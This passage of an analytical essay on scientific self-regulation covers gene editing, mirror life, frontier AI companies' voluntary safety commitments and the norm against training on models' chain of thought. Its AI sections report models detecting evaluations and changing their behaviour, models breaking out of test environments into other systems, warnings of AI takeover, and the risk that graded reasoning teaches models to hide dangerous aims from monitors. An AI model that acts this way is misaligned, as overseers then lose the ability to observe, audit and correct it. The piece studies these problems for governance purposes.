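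Cook-Deegan considers the damage to Cline's reputation the main punishment, and a fitting one for a man who may have wanted fame. It was the only penalty his peers could impose alone, since his employer controlled his post and his funder controlled his research money. However, the NIH had asked committees of scientists to judge the case, so Cline's peers largely decided what penalty he deserved and a government agency imposed it, though he remained a professor.

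### Editing future children

CRISPR, a tool that researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system in the early 2010s, cuts DNA at a chosen place and makes gene editing cheap and fairly precise. A person who grows from an edited embryo may pass the change on to descendants. Eighteen people met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss this, and articles in *Nature* and *Science* that spring urged researchers not to use the technique to make babies (Guttinger 2017, in *Trust in Science*). Almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington that December.

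David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the summit's organising committee. The committee stated that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use until researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. It said laboratory research on embryos could continue. But nobody had the job of deciding when an edit was safe enough or agreement broad enough, which is the uncertainty Hart expected in a society with rules and no officials.

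He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018. Doctors already had simpler ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for little benefit.

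Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and two of them, Craig Mello and Matthew Porteus, objected privately but did not raise a public alarm. Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, the Associated Press later reported. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more, but he remained an adviser until the news broke. Porteus, of Stanford, said he had told He Jiankui early that year that the plan was reckless and had assumed the criticism would stop him.

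Mello and Porteus had both told He Jiankui that they disapproved, but unlike Ju/'hoansi critics, they did not live alongside the offender and could not easily keep up the pressure. There was no international body they could report him to, and they could also tell themselves that a private conversation should stay confidential. In Cline's case, a rumour only had to travel within the NIH, which was already funding him.

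*MIT Technology Review* revealed the experiment in November 2018, days before He Jiankui was due to speak at a second summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers called his work irresponsible, and Baltimore said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter. The university dismissed him in January 2019, and no major journal published his paper.

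In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences and found that the group had forged ethical review documents. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. Scientists had condemned his work quickly and almost unanimously, but only the state could imprison him, and both responses came too late to prevent the editing of the children's genomes.

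### Private money

Leading scientists have disagreed about whether to make the restraint more formal. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for governments to commit to a moratorium on clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Others preferred to work out strict conditions for eventual use. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other bodies in the field asked for a ten-year international moratorium.

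Companies were then starting to move the other way. Manhattan Genomics, an American start-up founded in 2025, set out to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. Another, Preventive, announced the same year that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing. Both presented their work as research into whether the technique could be made safe, so announcing it did not break the norm against premature clinical use.

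A company with private investors does not need an NIH grant or a university post, and it may prefer to keep its results secret. Scientists can still refuse to work for it, and their criticism may put off some patients. But law now matters more than the profession's own sanctions. Since late 2015 the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company could look for a more permissive country, much as Cline did when his university delayed.

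### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life uses one form almost exclusively. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell built from such molecules.

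In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules and might respond poorly to reversed shapes. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to attack them. If mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, they might infect people, animals and plants and spread without natural limits. The scientists estimated that making one would take at least a decade. They proposed that researchers not try and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They said work on mirror-image molecules for medicines could continue.

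One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. Her signature carried weight because, like Cohen and Boyer in 1974, she was giving up work of her own.

Scientists discussed the subject again in 2025 at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. There was wide support for not making mirror cells, but much less agreement on which steps toward one should also be off limits. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. It could produce long-lasting drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. At the end of 2025, the restraint still depended mainly on the choices of researchers and funders. No one is known to have broken it, but no one is yet able to make a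 mirror cell.

A norm among scientists would do little to stop a government that wanted a weapon. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, took effect a month after the Asilomar conference. Johnson reports that in 1982 the NIH's committee decided not to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines because it thought the treaty already covered recombinant DNA.

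### Easy sacrifices

A sceptic could say that biologists give up only what they can easily do without. Few researchers in 2015 needed to create gene-edited babies, and almost nobody in 2024 was close to making a mirror cell. Recombinant DNA was much more valuable, and biologists soon loosened the limits on it. By July 1981 the NIH had exempted most experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. That year Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee rejected the idea and in 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

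Researchers had also found that genes move between species in nature and that the weakened bacteria were safer than they had feared. The Asilomar participants had said from the start that they would adjust the rules as they learned more. Because the benefits became obvious just as the risks came to seem smaller, the history cannot show which did more to loosen the rules. Cook-Deegan suspects that heavier or less flexible guidelines would have led to more breaches.

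The objection is therefore largely right that scientists gave up little by agreeing to these pauses, but such agreements can still be useful. It is easiest to agree on a limit before anyone has built a career or a company on crossing it. The limit becomes harder to maintain once people can benefit from crossing it. Heritable editing has reached that stage, and mirror ribosomes may bring mirror life closer to it.

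Guttinger raises a different problem with using Asilomar as a model. A temporary ban makes sense if researchers can study the danger safely in the meantime. Airlines, for example, banned electronic devices during take-off while engineers tested them on empty aircraft, and biologists could study recombinant bacteria in sealed laboratories. He argues that heritable editing cannot be tested safely in this way, because laboratory work cannot fully establish what an edit will do as a person develops. Mirror bacteria may pose a similar difficulty, since the most direct way to test whether they are dangerous would be to make them.

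### Who set the agenda

The scientists who called for these pauses also chose which dangers to discuss. At Asilomar they concentrated on whether germs might escape. Yi describes critics who complained that the meeting left out both broader moral and social questions and people whom the technology might affect. Before going to Stanford, Mertz had taken a class with the biologist Ethan Signer, who asked who would decide how to use gene manipulation, and on whom. The 1975 agenda included neither that question nor the effect of commerce on universities, although Stanford had already filed its patent application.

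A narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. Molecular biologists could settle how many air locks an experiment needed, but had no special authority on the ethics of redesigning people. The narrow agenda also meant that nobody had prepared rules suited to an experiment like Cline's. The guidelines dealt with escaping germs, and his UCLA plan called for cutting the DNA into fragments so that the guidelines would not apply. Cook-Deegan thinks this would have made the treatment riskier and less likely to work.

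The organisers of the 2015 summit asked for broad agreement in society but had no procedure for finding out whether it existed. The scientists who warned about mirror life published their reasons early and invited wider discussion, though again a group of experts had first defined the problem.

Biologists in the 1970s had some reason to fear that outsiders would forbid recombinant DNA research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted such research there until its residents were satisfied that it was safe. The city appointed a committee of citizens to investigate, and in early 1977 it let the research go ahead. At the end of 1978 the NIH added fourteen members to its own committee, six of whom were not biologists.

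## Frontier AI developers and their voluntary commitments

Biologists found it easiest to accept a limit before anyone had built a company that depended on crossing it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had already built their businesses and were competing to overtake one another when they made their first joint promises in 2023. They are few enough for their leaders to meet in one room, but they test their models privately, so if one tests carelessly, outsiders may not know.

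Frontier AI developers have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. Governments have usually asked for these commitments, and the companies have usually helped decide their content.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House under President Joe Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe them, the companies promised to:

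1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming
2. share information about dangers with governments and one another
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. label sound and images made by AI
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
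7. study risks to society
8. help to apply AI to problems such as climate change

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own previous best, which closed this gap for the companies that joined then.

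Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety commitments into practice. This work is closer to the chemical association's meetings than to the inspections that nuclear operators pay for.

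At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, much as members of Responsible Care chose their own targets. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

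These promises depended partly on who was in office. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden White House whether they would keep them. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024), only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

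### The road to the accord

In May 2026 Trump indefinitely postponed an order that would have set up government testing of advanced models, while executives he had invited to the signing ceremony were already travelling to Washington. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as key figures in the lobbying against the order.

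Voluntary arrangements took its place. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August the leading companies accepted a framework under which they may give the government a model up to 30 days before its release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the briefing who said it did not clearly define which models the framework covered. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so it can guide only the few companies that were told its terms.

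Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and says that OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. The three companies' disclosures show that developers sometimes reveal embarrassing facts about themselves. But a hacked organisation can publicise the incident itself, which gives the developer a reason to disclose it first. Developers don't have that reason to disclose a skipped safety test, because there is no hacked organisation that could reveal it.

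The next set of promises came from Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that he began thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner in late September. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then approached Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped to bring companies on board. Within days, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.)

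The successive lists of signatories overlap only in part:

| Company | White House 2023 | Forum member at end of 2024 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
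| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting on 29 September but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The developers have an association and a set of current promises, but the association does not represent everyone who made them. No body has power over all six signatories comparable to the Diamond Dealers Club's power over its members.

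### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, apart from the signatures. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
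2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses the same controls.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or what tests to run, nor does it require anyone to publish the results.

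It also set no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies on 3 December 2026 to agree on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance (CNA, 2026).

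These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor in December and receives the first report two years later will still have met its deadline.

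The audit may still do some good, because it gives people other than the managers who want to release a model a say in whether its safeguards work. Directors who have read a bad report will also find it harder to claim later that they did not know. But the auditor reports to the company that hired it, so a bad result may not embarrass executives in front of their rivals, as a bad grade from INPO does in the nuclear industry. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the independent directors would be reviewing the work of a man who can replace them.

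AI models are also difficult to audit in a way that reactors and chemical plants are not, because recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Even if an honest company gave an honest auditor full access, both could still misjudge how the model behaves in ordinary use. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judged that voluntary commitments by frontier developers had the weakest institutional design. He devised and applied the criteria himself, and he asks other analysts to test his ratings. He included the commitments because they are the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems, which is less open to dispute than the ratings.

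### How well companies kept the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count.

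The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the study's introduction, which lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but 23% in its results table, which gives Palantir full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The low scores may reflect secrecy more than weak security, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of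 the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their defences without helping thieves much.

Other scores were too high. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produced either. These eight still received four points, worth 13 percentage points of their total.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Because of several features of the data, this gap does not establish that belonging to an organised group made companies behave better.

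One indicator rewarded companies largely for being in the Forum, but dropping it narrows the gap only from about 34 percentage points to 32. The bigger problem is that the members were already different from the other ten companies. The members were large developers at or near the frontier, with more to report and more people to report it, while the others included Adobe, Salesforce and the data supplier Scale AI. Wang and colleagues thought that some commitments made little sense for companies that develop few models of their own.

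All six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Whatever made them keen to sign early could also have led them to join the Forum and publish more. Inflection, the seventh, did not join and scored 37%. This is consistent with membership helping, but Inflection is only one company and much smaller than the members.

The study also scored each company only once, whereas King and Lenox followed chemical plants for a decade and compared how members and non-members changed. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway. The same doubt applies to the accord, since the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of its steps. The scores also cover only public evidence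 up to the end of 2024, so they cannot show how well companies protect the far more capable models of 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also publish their own safety policies, which state which protections a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Some of these policies have let a company loosen its protections if a rival lacks them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

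Anthropic's policy changed more. The 2023 version could be loosened only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state on the way to causing a catastrophe. By October 2024 the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, and said it would publicly admit the danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

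The argument has some force, because if the danger comes from the most reckless company, a careful one that stops removes only its own share of the risk and gives up its influence over how others build AI. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But every developer can reason this way, and if each believes that its own contribution to the danger is small because the others will go ahead, all of them will go ahead.

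A company with such a clause is like Bicchieri's norm follower, who cooperates as long as she expects others to. The clause can also help deter rivals from dropping their safeguards. Suppose that two developers use the same costly safeguard and will compete for another ten quarters. One secretly drops it and gains 4 per quarter until the other finds out. The other then drops it too, leaving each 2 per quarter worse off than if both had kept it. The first company ends up 2 worse off overall if its rival finds out after three quarters (it gains 12, then loses 14), but 4 better off if the rival takes four (it gains 16, then loses 12).

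Companies therefore need to detect breaches quickly, but a company that reacts to weak evidence may be responding to a breach that never happened. Suppose five developers each assess the other four once a year, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging each rival lax. Across these 20 assessments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that loosens its safeguards because of a false alarm gives the other four a real reason to loosen theirs.

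A party that all the companies trusted could reduce both dangers by reporting whether each was keeping its commitments. In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, a judge with a register did this for merchants. The accord's auditors could do something similar, but only if rivals could see their findings. For now, a company that wants to use a competitor clause decides for itself what its rival has done. Employees could tell outsiders about a breach, but they may risk their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute, will not reassure them.

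### Antitrust law and joint restraint

If no company is willing to risk slowing down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this difficult because it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such cooperation in an essay on 12 September 2026, calling for slower progress across the industry and third-party evaluations. According to Hindustan Times, he warned that without a slowdown, an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year by directing a swarm of other agents. He asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them by issuing a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly expressed support the same day.

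Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they hope to represent paying subscribers throughout the United States. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, which is what the July statement said competition makes hardest.

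The plaintiffs' evidence, as reported, consists mainly of public statements. An essay and a few approving replies on one day may not amount to an agreement, especially since none specified who would slow down or by how much. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules and said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. But a suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Lawyers whose clients have been sued over supportive social media posts will be wary of a private meeting about how fast to train the next model.

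The law also limits the strongest sanction these companies have, which is to withhold computing power from a competitor that ignores safety rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic obtains computing power from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so some developers could cut off a competitor, as De Beers could once cut off a diamond cutter. The accord does not ask anyone to do this. If several companies agreed to refuse chips or data centres to a rival, they would risk the kind of antitrust suit that the Diamond Dealers Club once faced.

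Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that the administration rejected Amodei's request and that President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

Even without a waiver, regulators could issue guidance distinguishing two kinds of cooperation that public debate has tended to conflate. One is sharing a method for stopping models from hacking, which gives customers a safer product and lets companies keep competing. The other is agreeing to delay their next models, which directly reduces competition, whatever the companies' reasons. The accord mostly fits the first, legally safer kind, since its signatories promise to meet about standards and do not mention the speed of development. However, Trump's signature does not prevent a private citizen from suing.

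### When a promise becomes enforceable

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which may include companies that advertise safeguards they do not have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the companies gave the government a way to enforce their commitments by making them public, even though the accord contains no penalties.

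How much this helps depends on the wording of the promise. If a company falsely says it has hired an external auditor, the FTC has a simple case. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove, and a company can hardly break a promise that it "will aim to" hold a meeting. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. The companies' lawyers have good reason to advise the opposite, since a regulator or a disappointed customer can test any precise statement. The legal threat may therefore make companies keep their existing promises but word future ones more vaguely.

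A government that can punish broken promises may also use that power for other ends. Cato complains that the accord does not say what counts as "robust", whether a clean audit would protect a company from prosecution, or which penalties officials may choose. Cato also notes that the government has already used export controls against some of Anthropic's models. Medieval merchants had similar trouble with the French crown, which could enforce their contracts but could also arrest them to extract money. A company that fears arbitrary treatment may follow the task force's wishes closely, but it will then be obeying officials rather than a norm it shares with its competitors.

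### A head start for the signatories

The accord's supporters do not claim that it solves the problem, and Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Cato supports it, arguing that detailed regulation written in advance tends to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation, whereas companies that choose their own auditors can adapt as the technology changes. Auditors may also find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If a disaster happens, their reports would help a court tell an accident from recklessness. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law, which the companies would already have tried out.

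Critics told the Associated Press that this puts too much faith in the companies. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve.

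Another objection is that the signatories have written rules that suit themselves. Zuckerberg lobbied against a government testing regime in May and drafted a voluntary alternative in September. The biologists who called a voluntary pause in the 1970s also acted before Congress could, but their pause stopped experiments that several of them wanted to do, while the accord does not require any company to stop anything.

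Smaller developers had no say in the accord. Cato, which broadly approves of it, worries that courts could come to treat it as the normal standard of care, and that these developers may then have to follow it. Audits also burden small companies more. A $5 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $20 million.

For now, only the companies that accepted the accord bear this burden, so it does not yet shut anyone out. A newcomer can ignore it and spend the money on something else. The August framework, under which the government reviews leading models in private, is more open to the charge of favouring incumbents. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of such models told Nolan they feared customers would prefer products with the government's approval, although others expected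 the lighter rules to help companies trying to catch up.

Leaving companies out also weakens the promises of those that sign. Zhipu signed at Seoul, but no Chinese company signed the accord. After Amodei's essay, the state newspaper *China Daily* mocked the proposed cooperation as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models are close behind the American ones, have made no promise to the White House. An American developer whose policy lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival lacks them could cite any of the three as a reason to do so.

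## AI safety researchers and the norm on model reasoning

An American AI developer can loosen its safeguards without a rival's permission, but its own staff may object. Some of these employees belong to a loose community of AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers in this community work for the companies they hope to restrain.

### A community without a roll

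The AI safety research community is a mass, because nobody keeps a list of its members, can admit or expel them, or can speak for them all. Its researchers read the same papers and argue on the same websites, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Much of the work done outside companies depends on a few charitable funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

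But the field contains organised groups. Redwood Research and METR, both nonprofits, each have a staff, a budget and someone in charge. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, and METR evaluates companies' models. People also move between such groups and the companies. Tomek Korbak went to OpenAI from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni went there from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Ryan Greenblatt, once Redwood's chief scientist, now works for METR. The people who propose norms, investigate breaches and criticise offenders therefore often know one another, as the members of Polish circles did. But some of the researchers are paid by the AI companies, whereas the Prussian schools did not pay the Polish volunteers.

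The wider community is harder to measure. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that one of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees of frontier developers. If she was right, these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. But signing a petition takes little effort, so the number of signatures does not show how many people would risk a job over a norm.

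### A norm with exceptions built in

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text sometimes reveals that a model intends to misbehave. During training, companies score what a model does and adjust the model to score higher. If they also score the written reasoning, the model may learn to write what looks good, and the text becomes a less reliable guide to its intentions. Many safety researchers therefore support a norm against rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning in training.

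In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that developers should protect their ability to read models' reasoning. OpenAI researchers had given similar advice that March. Of the paper's 41 authors, 24 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, so employees of rival companies could agree on a position that their employers had not adopted.

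Korbak and colleagues asked developers to find ways to measure how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not want an absolute rule. They thought a company might reasonably accept slightly less revealing reasoning if training on that reasoning made the model much better behaved, and they warned that firm commitments could block better safety methods.

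In January 2026 the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the idea. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended, as an industry norm, that developers "all else equal" prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice". It also recommended that they prefer designs that force a model to write down long reasoning, at least until researchers have an equally good way to see what the model is doing. The brief added that other considerations could override several of its recommendations.

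The association's support matters because it gave the norm the backing of employers as well as employees. But the wording leaves the uncertainty that Hart described. If a company deliberately trains on written reasoning because it thinks this will make the model safer, nobody has the job of deciding whether it has broken the norm. The best-known breaches so far were accidents, which are easier to judge because a company that tries to avoid the practice and then finds it has done it anyway has failed by its own standard.

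### How the breaches came to light

Outsiders cannot watch a company train a model, so they usually learn of a breach only if the company finds and reports it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed its models' written reasoning to the software that scores them. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, all in three areas: operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned.

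Redwood Research's response, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, pointed out that Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. The reasoning of a still earlier model, Opus 4, had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. METR helped clarify that case.

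Redwood Research guessed that one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a process for catching most such errors before training. It admitted it was speculating about what had happened inside Anthropic. It also thought Anthropic took more care over the parts of the company's safety plan that Anthropic relied on more heavily. Redwood's main worry was that similar carelessness could be disastrous with more powerful models.

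Redwood praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training for such errors and found some, affecting under 3.8% of samples for the worst-affected model. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of the findings before publishing them.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the errors had probably done little damage. The reviewer wrote that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models. He saw perhaps a 3% chance that the errors had taught the models to leave signs of dangerous aims out of their reasoning.

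The review also changed what OpenAI published. The first draft left out facts that Redwood Research needed to judge the main claims, and OpenAI's staff added answers to Redwood's most important questions. OpenAI kept some information secret for commercial reasons. Redwood said the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable evidence. This kind of outside review is more than public relations, but it is much weaker than an inspection because the company decides what the reviewer sees.

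Anthropic's problem was more widespread than it had thought. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company admitted that it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. Its new estimates for six models ranged from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, with 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview was lower than in April, but the company described its estimates as lower bounds. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic aims to reduce the share to below 0.1% with new controls.

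The error recurred in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after the April disclosure, so public criticism had not been enough to prevent it. But part of their training may have happened before April, and the later discoveries suggest that the company kept looking for errors.

### Criticising companies that confess

Neither company is known to have paid a fine or lost a customer. The sanctions were embarrassment and criticism, and both depended on the companies disclosing what they had done. The Ju/'hoansi seldom faced this difficulty, because people living in one camp can see much of what their neighbours do.

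Suppose a company finds an error that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering on their own. If the company would lose 10 points of reputation by being exposed, it loses 1 point on average by hiding the error. It will keep quiet if it expects to lose 2 points by confessing, and confess if it expects to lose 0.5. Critics who want to hear about the next breach therefore have a reason to be gentler with a company that confesses than with one that somebody else exposes.

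Redwood thanked both companies for reporting their errors but criticised the carelessness that had caused them. The UCSF biologists who kept quiet about their breach in 1977 had no such encouragement to report it.

Leniency can also weaken the norm, because a company has little reason to stop making mistakes if praise for honesty fully makes up for the embarrassment. Redwood kept some pressure on Anthropic by estimating in its reviews how easily the company could have avoided its errors, which helped readers judge how much blame it deserved. The companies' own safety staff probably add to the pressure, since several of them had signed the 2025 paper and most researchers would dislike seeing their employer break a norm they helped to write.

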